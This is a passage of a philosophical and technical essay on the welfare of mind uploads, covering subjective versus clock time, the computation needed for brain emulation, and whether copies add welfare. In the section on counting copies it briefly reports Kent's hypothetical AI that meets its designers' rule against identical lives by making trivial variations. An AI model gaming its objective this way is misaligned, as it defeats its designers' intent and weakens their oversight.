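Devin Kalish's *The Subject in Subjective Time* gives a fuller defence of subjective time. Kalish asks readers to imagine waking up in an arcade and discovering that their whole life so far was a game, which ran their brain so fast that it all took a few minutes. Everyone else in the arcade thinks it was only a few minutes. Kalish doubts that anyone could accept that decades of joy and suffering amounted to so little time, but worries that this reaction might be a kind of delusion, as if the player had been given false memories of a long life. Kalish therefore looks for a principle to support it.

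The principle begins with whom welfare is for. On what Kalish calls the container view, welfare is a quantity of good in the world and people are the containers that hold it, so it is natural to add it up by the clock. On the subject view, welfare is good because it is good for someone, so it should be added up over the subject's own progress through life. Let *E*(*t*) be how well things are going for the subject at clock time *t*, and let *T*(*t*) be how much subjective time the subject has lived through by then. The two totals are

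container view: ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

subject view: ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

where *T*′(*t*) is the subject's speed. For an upload at 1,000 times human speed, *T*′ is 1,000. If *E* is constant, a calendar year comes to *E* on the container view and 1,000*E* on the subject view.

Kalish's proposal identifies the subject with a stream of thought. Mogensen replied to Kalish that people might just as well be their feelings, in which case the speed of their thoughts doesn't determine how much of the subject there is. This objection is good when thoughts speed up and feelings don't, but weaker for an emulation, where both speed up together. Kalish also compares experience with other brain processes. A brain running at half speed takes twice as long to complete the same number of neural firings, and nobody would say that it had more firings because each one took longer. It would be strange to count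 experience differently. Kalish accepts that consciousness may be an exception and doesn't regard the case as complete.

For uploads, subjective time still looks like the better measure. Mogensen shows that nobody has a good account of why the feeling of slow time should matter in itself. But the value of running an upload faster depends instead on whether the same mental events add up to the same welfare however quickly they happen. Nobody has proved that they do, but denying it has very strange consequences.

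### Evidence from animals

Some animals may experience more subjective time in a day than people do. Much of the evidence concerns critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. That rate is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher and 15 for the leatherback turtle. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports values from about 7 to about 200 across more than 70 species.

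*The Subjective Experience of Time* (Schukraft, 2020) estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally. Using 13 measures, Schukraft concluded that the fastest animals have at most about a hundred times the subjective rate of the slowest, with humans somewhere in the middle. Songbirds and honeybees might have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people. Flicker thresholds alone are weak evidence. Rethink Priorities put the chance that they roughly track subjective time at only about 40%, even under ideal conditions. One problem is that a person's threshold falls in dim light, but their experience doesn't slow down.

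In his summary, Mogensen suggests that a figure between 10% and 30% is more plausible than Schukraft's 70%. He doubts that differences between species in their rates of experience matter, though he is no more doubtful than Schukraft that these differences exist.

Schukraft argues that subjective duration matters by analogy with intensity. If two people receive the same electric shock and one suffers more, their suffering matters, not the strength of the shock. Schukraft thinks the same should apply to duration. Mogensen replies by distinguishing how long a hand touches a hot stove from how long the burning sensation lasts. He says only the sensation matters, but an ordinary clock can time it. He seems to be right that the analogy doesn't favour either subjective time or clock time.

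The animal evidence has little bearing on uploads. Biologists need indirect measures because they don't know how fast a flycatcher's mind runs, whereas engineers would set an upload's speed. With a good enough camera, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed should see flicker at up to about 60,000 flashes a second. Its engineers would learn nothing new from this, and they couldn't use a flicker test to find out whether the extra experience counted as more welfare.

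### What follows if clock time is the measure

Mogensen's paper argues against weighting experiences by their felt duration, but it doesn't argue for using clock time, the obvious alternative. In his summary, he accepts that his view gives more weight to slow animals such as turtles and much less to fast digital minds. He doesn't discuss what this implies about how much welfare extra computation would produce.

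The earlier formula took *q* to be welfare per hour of experience. Suppose instead that a mind gains *q* for every hour on the clock, however fast it runs. Then, for *N* minds running at speed *s* for *T* hours,

welfare = *N·T·q*

while computation is still *N·s·T·c*. The return is therefore *q*/(*s·c*). Speed no longer cancels, and halving it doubles the return. The table below gives one upload the same budget and running cost as in the earlier example, and takes *q* to be 1 on either measure.

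| Speed | Time on the clock | Hours of experience | Welfare by subjective time | Welfare by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times human speed | 1 day | 2,400 | 2,400 | 24 |
| Human speed | 100 days | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| One hundredth of human speed | 10,000 days (about 27 years) | 2,400 | 2,400 | 240,000 |

If welfare should be measured by clock time, anyone who wants the most welfare from a data centre should run its happy minds as slowly as the hardware and storage allow, and its unhappy minds as fast as possible. A thousand subjective years of agony, run in an hour, would be no worse than an ordinary hour of agony. Kalish cannot accept this sort of conclusion, and refuses to swap one second of agony for half a second that feels like a million years.

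A defender of clock time could accept these results, which are strange but not contradictory. One commenter on Mogensen's summary, using a toy model of a mind, accepted that running the mind at half speed would double its welfare.

One could also say that pleasure becomes less intense as a mind slows down. This would completely cancel the advantage of slow running only if intensity fell in proportion to speed, and then measuring welfare by clock time would give the same totals as measuring it by subjective time.

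A slowed computer may instead produce experience only while its circuits are switching, in which case longer waits between steps would add none. That would also remove most of the disagreement, because the total amount of experience would depend on how many steps the computer carried out. Running more slowly would increase the total only if each switch took longer.

Very slow minds raise a further problem for measuring welfare by clock time. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* quotes, asks what happens if someone pauses a computation halfway through an experience and leaves it for 1,000 years. If a pleasure lasts through the pause, it gives a thousand years of welfare without any computation. If it stops, a defender of clock time has to explain why a computer that takes one step every thousand years is any different. On the subjective measure, a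 pause doesn't change the total welfare.

This counts heavily against clock time as a measure of what an upload gains. The upload in the bottom row of the table has no experience that the one in the top row lacks. It might like to be around for 27 years to see what happens in the world, but that is a different benefit from more pleasure. None of this refutes Mogensen's narrower claim that felt duration is irrelevant in itself, since that could be true even if clock time is also the wrong measure.

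### Projects, and friends who run at ordinary speed

Pleasure is the easiest good to measure in hours. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, holds that longer-lasting desires have more ethical weight and that their duration, like that of pleasure, should be measured in subjective time. But many desires are about the outside world. An upload may want its grandchildren to do well, and running the upload 1,000 times faster won't make them do any better.

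The welfare from finished projects depends less on how one measures time, because one can count the projects. As Kalish notes, speeding up or slowing down a whole life leaves the number of achievements in it unchanged. An upload that worked on mathematics could do a thousand years' research in a calendar year, and each proof would be as much of an achievement as if it had taken longer on the clock. But an upload that studied living cells at the same speed would have to wait nearly three subjective years for the result of a one-day experiment. It could pause or slow down in the meantime, but then it would lose the benefit of being fast.

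Friendship has the same problem. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost 17 subjective hours for a biological friend who took a minute to answer a question, and a three-hour dinner would last 125 subjective days. An upload that always ran at this speed could easily end up lonelier than before, which would lower its welfare rate. But it could have friends who ran just as fast. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship may come down to things like loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. Uploads running at the same speed could develop all of these together. On an objective-list theory, the value of speed therefore depends on how much of a good life can take place among minds and things that are equally fast.

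### Whether this separates uploads from native minds

The dispute about time affects uploads and native digital minds in much the same way, because engineers could choose the speed of either. If clock time were the right measure, both would gain from running more slowly, not faster. Native minds would also keep their 25-fold advantage from the earlier example if both ran at the same speed. The price of faster hardware and the risk of boredom don't depend on which measure of time is right.

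Uploads and native minds also differ in some smaller ways. Most of the people an upload cares about may be biological, at least at first, whereas engineers could create native minds in groups that all ran at the same speed. Subjective time also has a clearer meaning for an upload, because its speed can be compared with that of the brain it came from, while a native mind has no such original. Mogensen doubts that there is a common unit for amounts of thought in very different minds, and compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

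The choice between measuring welfare by subjective time and by clock time may matter most to the person who uploads. By subjective time, they can keep gaining from more computation within a calendar year. By clock time, running faster than a human would give them no more pleasure that year, so their welfare would level off much as a biological person's does. More computation could still produce more welfare by increasing the number of native minds or uploads, but the additional uploads might not increase the welfare of the person who uploaded.

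## How much computation an hour of emulated life takes

Running an upload faster gives it more subjective time, but each subjective hour takes some amount of computation, *c* in the earlier formula. *c* is probably higher for an upload than for a native digital mind of equal ability because of emulation overhead. When a brain recognises a face, signals pass through huge numbers of neurons and synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another, and an emulation has to compute what happens at each one.

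An upload also has to reproduce brain regions that Shulman and Bostrom think matter little to welfare, which the designer of a native mind could leave out. It is hard to say how much computation leaving them out would save. One such region might be the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement and has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons (80%), according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But most of an emulation's computation is used to simulate synapses, and most cerebellar neurons have few of them, so omitting the cerebellum would save much less than 80% of the computation.

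### Estimates for a human brain

Estimates usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They give the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that would run an emulation at human speed, and multiplying this by 3,600 gives *c*.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), gives separate estimates for different levels of biological detail. Four are below, with memory in petabytes (millions of gigabytes).

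| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s at human speed | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of 10¹⁵ pieces of neuron | 10²² | 10 |
| Metabolism | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ pieces | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The electrophysiological estimate assumes that a computer updates each compartment (a piece of a neuron) 10,000 times a second, using 1,000 FLOP per update. The figure for a spiking network looks too low, because its stated inputs (10 FLOP for each of 10¹⁵ connections, 1,000 times a second) multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

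Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of this century if electrophysiological detail is enough. Their more optimistic projection assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate, so that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019. That was too early, since the supercomputer El Capitan reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million.

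Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) based their own estimates on two reference models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage slowly drains away, and fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. This takes only 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the flow of ions through each, and has synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly after use. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report, puts the needs of a human-scale model at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That rate of computation is about a tenth of the theoretical peak of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) built by xAI.

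The real figure for an upload could be much higher. Neither reference model can form new long-term memories, and uploading would be a poor way to survive without that ability. Both models also leave out glial cells and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions. More detailed models could also need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and the computation required would rise roughly in proportion.

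Memory and communication may limit emulation more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that they are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. A conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, so it constantly moves data between memory and processors and between chips. Every two years, processors have become about three times faster, but data transfer has become only 1.6 times faster for memory and 1.4 times faster for the links between chips. Between the Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory only about 540-fold.

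### What simulations have reproduced so far

Supercomputers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The researchers used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small region and how likely different regions were to connect, then drew the individual synapses at random. The synapses didn't change during a run, so the model couldn't learn. The researchers simulated a healthy brain at rest and one with epilepsy. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, activity was steady in the healthy version and more erratic in the epileptic one.

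CerebroSim is far from an upload, because Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation includes an accurate map of the synapses, and CerebroSim's synapses are random, not copied from anyone's brain. The random wiring also lets CerebroSim use less memory than an upload could, since it can recreate a synapse from a random seed whenever a signal reaches it, instead of storing it. In a test on under 1% of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. A person's memories presumably depend on their particular synapses, so an upload would have to store every synapse.

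CerebroSim also shows that brain simulations run inefficiently on ordinary computers. It sustained 24 petaflop/s (2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), about 1% of its processors' theoretical peak. For each signal, the computer must look up scattered items in memory and do very little arithmetic on each. Messages between processors average 357 bytes and would use about 4.4% of each link's capacity if the software sent them one at a time. Engineers can design native minds around operations that chips do well, so counting operations alone probably understates an upload's disadvantage.

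Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Lu and colleagues, with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating an hour of brain activity therefore took three to five days and 0.9 to 1.7 million GPU-hours. After Lu and colleagues fitted the model to a person's brain scans, its activity correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons, so this correlation is weak evidence that the individual simulated neurons behaved correctly.

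Supercomputers can simulate far fewer neurons when each one is modeled in more detail. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex that used realistic neurons with many compartments. It needed 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate 9 million neurons, about a ten-thousandth of the number in CerebroSim.

Even with the male fruit fly's complete wiring diagram, the results are still modest. After the diagram's release, hobbyists connected models of the fly's brain to video games and robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind several of these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The model that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained too heavily on one song, made little use of its visual input, and couldn't play other songs.

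### How large the overhead might be

Estimating the overhead also requires a figure for the native mind. The usual choice comes from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, in which Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

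Carlsmith's main method starts from the signals that neurons send one another. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks would also cover learning and the neurons' own calculations. The table compares this range with two of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail.

| Emulation | FLOP per subjective hour (*c*) | Overhead if a native mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Overhead if it needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹³ FLOP/s |
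|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 1,000 times | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Electrophysiology (10²² FLOP/s) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 million times | 100,000 to 1 billion times |

Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would give an overhead of 10,000, while the invented example at the start assumed an overhead of only five. If an hour of life were equally good for both kinds of mind, an overhead of 1,000 would mean that a native mind got 1,000 times as much welfare from the same computation.

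But these figures are estimates of two different quantities. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to do what the brain can do, and the computer doesn't have to work in the same way or be conscious. The minimum may be far lower. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do.

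Nobody knows how much computation a conscious native mind would need. If consciousness requires something close to the detail of a real brain, a native mind might need nearly as much computation as an upload. But a mind doesn't need every human ability to enjoy itself, so a happy native mind might need far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how much more computation an upload might need than a native mind with the same abilities, assuming the native mind would be conscious at all.

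### The price of speed

On the website for his book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson estimates that an upload's cost is proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. This would keep *c* the same across that range. The idea is that a brain's many slow neurons all work at once, so engineers could speed up an emulation by adding processors and giving each one fewer neurons to simulate.

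One objection is that chips become less efficient at higher clock frequencies. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, and higher frequencies need higher voltages, so each operation takes more energy. This matters less if the extra speed comes from more processors, since each can run at its most efficient frequency.

Adding processors also brings diminishing returns. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can't be divided among processors, no number of processors can make it run more than 1/*f* times as fast. If *f* is 0.1%, the limit is 1,000. For a brain model, the most likely obstacle is communication between processors. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times as fast. But a model of half a brain on eight times as many nodes ran only about 5.7 times as fast, because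 the nodes spent too much time waiting for messages. Each simulated second therefore took about 40% more total machine time than it had on the original number of nodes.

Neuroscientists would like a hundredfold speed-up. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, report that conventional machines still cannot achieve this, again because of communication and memory access. They suggest using commercial chips that keep much more of their memory beside the processors.

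The speed of light ultimately limits how fast an emulation can run. In CerebroSim, a signal between neurons takes 76 time steps on average to arrive, because biological nerve fibres are slow. At 0.1 milliseconds a step, that is 7.6 milliseconds, which is plenty of time for a computer running at human speed to deliver the signal. At 10,000 times human speed, the computer would have only 0.76 microseconds, less than the 1.07 microseconds a single hop between LineShine's nodes takes. At a million times human speed, it would have 7.6 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 2.3 metres. Hanson's upper figure therefore seems physically possible, but only for a machine a few metres across at most, with far faster connections than today's supercomputers have.

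An upload that fast would also be isolated. Even at the speed of light, a message would take nearly two subjective hours to reach a friend 1,000 kilometres away and come back.

At low speeds, memory becomes the main cost. A slow upload needs less computation per hour on the clock, but its data take up just as much space. Let *K* be the price of the computation for one subjective hour, and *M* the price of storing the upload's data for one hour on the clock. At *s* times human speed,

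price of a subjective hour = *K* + *M*/*s*.

The two costs are equal when *s* = *M*/*K*, and slowing an upload below that speed saves little per clock hour. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) reports that Hanson used this reasoning to estimate the slowest speed at which anyone would want to run an upload. His range was from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth, at which an upload would have lived for about a year since the universe began.

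That estimate relied on the relative prices of computing and memory in 2015. The price of computing has since fallen faster than the price of memory, which suggests that the slowest worthwhile speed is now higher. The same limit would apply to anyone who measured welfare by clock time and wanted to run happy minds as slowly as possible.

Reversible hardware could reduce the energy needed for an hour of emulated life. Ordinary chips constantly erase information, and by Landauer's principle erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A reversible circuit would avoid most of this erasing, and the energy it wasted per operation would be roughly proportional to its speed. At half speed it would use a quarter of the power for twice as long, and so half the energy per subjective hour. Many slow circuits could therefore match the speed of a few fast ones while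 using less energy, though the extra circuits would cost money. Nobody has built a reversible computer large enough to run a mind.

At speeds well below the physical limits, the extra resources needed to run a mind faster look small next to the possible overhead of emulation. Native minds would also need extra resources to run faster, although engineers could design them to need less communication between distant parts.

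### How far engineers could cut the overhead

Engineers could remove some of the overhead without changing the emulated mind. A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds makes 10,000 updates per synapse per second. If the neuron feeding a synapse fires once a second, nearly all of those updates are unnecessary. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could reduce the computation for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude.

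Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the two methods to be about equally fast, but they compared the event-driven method with a program that updated only the neurons at every step, not the synapses. The savings would be smaller in very active networks, and detailed neuron models are hard to run with event-driven programs because their voltages change continuously. These programs still have to store every synapse, so they do little to reduce memory use.

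Simpler models of neurons could save more. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss a model by Eugene Izhikevich that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard model of ion channels. Izhikevich's model can reproduce 21 features of how neurons fire and the Hodgkin–Huxley model 19, although only the Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the underlying biology. Switching to Izhikevich's model would save about 99% of the computation for each neuron, but it would be safe only if the details inside a neuron made no important difference to when it fired.

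Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is for a simplified model of the brain that reproduces the signals between cells and leaves out or summarises most of what happens inside them. If such a model kept a person's actual synapses and the ways in which they change, it might count as an upload, and most of the overhead in the table would then be gone. A native mind could still need less computation, because its designers could leave out abilities that an upload would have to keep.

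The next step would be to stop simulating individual neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, argues that neuroscience still needs models that leave out individual signals while keeping enough biology to be useful. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of 10⁸ groups of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure for a mind of human ability. But a model that averages over groups of neurons may lose the differences between synapses that hold a particular person's memories.

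At some point, an optimised emulation stops being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how much biological detail an emulation must match. They describe a more practical standard from Sandberg and Bostrom, which allows errors smaller than the brain's own random variation from one trial to the next. This seems a sensible way to judge a shortcut. If a shortcut changes an upload's brain activity less than ordinary noise would, it is hard to see how it could threaten the person's survival. But small errors can build up, so engineers would have to check that the shortcut didn't gradually change the upload's memories or character.

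An upload could behave like the original person and still fail this test. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although its wiring diagram came from an animal without legs. Similarly, engineers might replace most of an upload with a network that needed little computation and had learned to talk and act like the original person. The upload could convince the person's friends, but Chalmers's argument for upload consciousness would no longer apply, because it depends on keeping the brain's causal organisation.

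## Whether copies add welfare, and to whom

Once engineers have one working upload, they can make another by copying its data, and then pay only to run it. The earlier formula gives ten uploads ten times the welfare of one. This may be wrong if the ten are exactly alike, because they might share a single experience. Even if the formula is right, the person whose mind the engineers copied may receive none of the extra welfare.

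### Whether a second run adds experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. On the view Bostrom calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel the same, while on the rival view, Unification, there is one experience with two physical bases. Neither view is about personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, and two people might share one experience.

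Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is about pain. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, and a hedonist has no reason to object. Torture would also cause no pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. Bostrom thought it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then ever cause or prevent any pain.

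Unification, the view that identical experiences merge into one, would also make it hard to learn anything in an infinite universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers would mistakenly see a reading of 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if it is correct, far more observers see it than see 3.1. Under unification, each possible experience would occur exactly once, and readings of 3.1 would be as common as readings of 2.7.

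Bostrom admits that a defender of Unification might find another way to avoid these results. The pain case is still very hard to answer, and it doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

If Duplication is true, it matters what counts as a second run. Bostrom and Shulman, who hold that two runs give twice the experience, specify in a footnote that the runs must be independent. Bostrom explains why in an earlier paper, where he imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then pull the two halves apart. At the end there are two computers and two streams of experience. Bostrom thinks the second stream begins when the insulation goes in, because only then could one half respond to a different input without affecting the other.

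Thicker wires therefore add no experience, and neither do doubled components whose outputs are immediately recombined. If that is right, a computer that performs each small step twice to catch errors does twice the computation but produces only one experience, while the same hardware arranged as two separate machines would produce two.

Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. A computer whose parts give the right output only with a certain probability might, by luck, complete a run without a mistake. Bostrom suggests that such a run might contain, say, 0.85 of an experience, because it would be arbitrary to pick an exact level of reliability at which experience begins. The experience would feel the same, so the upload would notice nothing. If Bostrom is right, unreliable hardware could reduce an upload's welfare without the upload ever being able to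 report it.

### Identical lives and different lives

Even if a second run adds experience, it might not add value. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) assumes for the sake of argument that emulations are conscious and preserve identity, and imagines that Alice, Bob and others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that leaves their brains intact. There is just time to scan them. Engineers can then run either the rest of Alice's life *N* times or the lives of *N* different people, in both cases all at once or one after another.

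Each computer is sealed off from the world and contains a virtual environment rich enough for a good life. The programs all use the same prepared list of random numbers, so every run of Alice's life is identical. No Alice knows about any other.

Kent finds no good reason to prefer simultaneous runs to successive ones, as long as no catastrophe interrupts the series. The choice between Alice and the others is harder. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *NV*, and Alice is cheaper because the engineers need only one scan and can optimise one emulation. Kent tests two principles that oppose this reasoning:

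- Replication futility: running Alice's life *N* times is no more valuable than running it once.
- Replication inferiority: running Alice's life *N* times is less valuable than running *N* different lives.

Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He would be happy to be promised an extra year of life as an emulation, but not much happier to hear that other computers would repeat the same year exactly. The usual explanation of diminishing value doesn't apply here. An eleventh orange is worth less because the eater has already had ten, but the eleventh Alice hasn't lived any of the other Alices' lives. Fairness is another possible explanation, since it seems wrong to give Alice *N* lives and Bob none.

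Fairness and variety may well matter, but they are separate from welfare. Someone could believe that a billion Alices have a billion times the welfare of one and still prefer a billion different people. Replication futility is a more serious challenge to the view that copies add welfare, because it implies that the repeats add nothing even for Alice. But Kent considers only good lives. If Alice's life were one of constant agony, replication futility would imply that running it a billion more times made nothing worse. This is Bostrom's pain case again, and it seems a strong reason to reject the principle.

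Kent endorses neither principle and concludes that, as far as Kent knows, nobody claims to have a fully satisfactory answer. If replication futility were true, *N* identical uploads would have the welfare of one but use *N* times the computation, so welfare per unit of computation would fall from *q/c* to *q*/(*N·c*).

### Copies that diverge

Most copies would not stay identical. If two copies of an upload read different messages, their brain activity would differ almost at once. Under Unification, any difference in what the copies experience means that there are two experiences instead of one, so changing the shade of one pixel for one copy could double the number of experiences.

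Kent thinks one briefly altered pixel couldn't make a large difference to value, so if a second identical life adds no value, a second life that differs only by that pixel should add very little. Anyone who accepts this needs a way to measure how similar two lives are. Kent supposes that the value of a group of lives depends partly on the distance *d*(*L*, *L*′) between each pair of lives *L* and *L*′, but nobody knows how to calculate *d*.

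How we count copies could become a practical problem. Kent imagines an artificial intelligence that tries to create as many emulated lives as possible. It would find the life that was easiest to emulate and run copies of it everywhere. If its designers told it not to count identical lives, it would make trivial variations on that life.

A measure of similarity could also do harm, because it might imply that some groups of living people are worth less because their members are too alike. Kent warns that people could use such arguments to dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests that any sensible measure may treat all existing people as infinitely far apart for practical purposes. Even identical twins would then count in full. Copies of an upload would presumably count in full too once they had lived apart for long enough, though Kent's paper doesn't settle how long that would take.

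On Duplication, similarity between copies doesn't affect their total welfare, and on Unification it stops mattering as soon as their experiences differ. Only a gradual discount for similarity would reduce the total welfare of ten uploads with different jobs and friends, and that discount should shrink as their lives diverge. The formula is therefore fairly reliable for ordinary copies, but more doubtful for exact replays.

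### Minds with backups

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats copies as special for a different reason. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he suggests that deleting the last copy of an upload should count as murder because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one, so deleting it looks more like property damage. He likes this account because it doesn't require anyone to know whether uploads are conscious.

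Aaronson contrasts uploads with biological people, whom it may be impossible to copy exactly. Quantum mechanics rules out any procedure that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. If human choices depend on such states, no scan could capture everything relevant about a brain. Aaronson presents this only as a possibility worth exploring. A commenter on the forum thread *Scott Aaronson on free will* replies that engineers could still build copyable imitations good enough to fool a person's close friends, and that the puzzles about copying would apply to these imitations.

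On this account, whether deleting a program is murder could depend on whether there is a printout of its code in a closet on the other side of the world. Aaronson raises this odd consequence about AI systems in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. Even when a backup exists, deleting an upload destroys the memories and relationships it has formed since the backup, which could be ten years' worth.

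None of this makes a copy's life less good while it lasts. Aaronson's proposal is about how bad it is to destroy a mind, mostly for everyone else. An upload with a thousand backups could enjoy a concert as much as one with none, and torture would hurt it just as much.

### An upload that splits into ten

Suppose technicians pause an upload called Mira, copy her data onto ten new machines, erase the old machine and start all ten copies. Each runs at human speed for ten days, or 240 hours. At the rates of computation and welfare in the first example, the copies use 240,000 units of computation and produce 2,400 units of welfare. Without the split, Mira would have had 240 units over the same ten days. The world gains 2,160 units, but how much of that goes to Mira depends on what happens to a person who divides.

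| View | What happens to Mira | Her gain compared with not splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy is a new person | She dies, and ten people with her memories begin | −240 |
| Parfit's view | She is none of the ten, but has what matters in survival with each | About 0, perhaps somewhat more |
| Branching identity | All ten continue her life | Up to 2,160, if the branches' welfare adds up for her |

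The first view is most appealing when the original brain survives, as BioDave's did, and people call the upload "just a copy". Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, calls this circular because it assumes that "you" refers to the person in the old body. Wiley compares uploading to cell division, which produces two cells equally descended from the first.

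The comparison fits Mira even better, since she has no biological body to mark one of the ten as the original. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving from one computer to another can preserve what people want from survival. Suppose the technicians had left her old machine running. If Bostrom and Shulman are right, being on that machine would be a poor reason to call one copy Mira and the others new people, and so to conclude that she gained nothing.

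Parfit argues that division shouldn't be treated as death, because either resulting person would have been enough for survival if the other had not existed, and a second success shouldn't turn survival into death. Kent quotes Parfit's summary, "Two does not equal zero." It is less clear whether two resulting people are better than one. Parfit grants that someone might welcome division because the two lives together would contain twice as many years, but concludes that division is about as good as ordinary survival, slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others. As Kent points out, Parfit never explains why the extra years count for so little.

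Kent suspects that Parfit was inclined to accept something like replication futility, but this may read too much into the passage. Parfit was asking how good division is for the person who divides. Division could be no better for that person than ordinary survival and still double the amount of welfare in the world.

A likelier explanation is that nobody lives the combined time as a single life. Each copy of Mira has 240 hours and doesn't remember the other copies' hours. If the technicians instead ran one Mira at ten times human speed for ten days, they would use the same amount of computation, and she would have 2,400 hours in which each day could build on the last. An upload who wants a longer life should therefore prefer speed to copies, at least if subjective time is the right measure and she can find enough to do.

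Defenders of branching identity, including Wiley, hold that a person's identity can continue along several branches at once. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, like a novel as opposed to a particular printed book. A person could then have many instances, just as a novel can have many printed copies.

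But if Mira is the abstract pattern that all ten copies share, it isn't obvious that she gains when there are more of them. Printing more copies of a novel doesn't make its story longer. It also isn't obvious that an abstract pattern can enjoy anything, since the enjoyment takes place in the copies. Wiley also treats identity as a pattern, but thinks that copies come to represent different patterns once their states differ, so after a day or so one copy would gain nothing from another's holiday.

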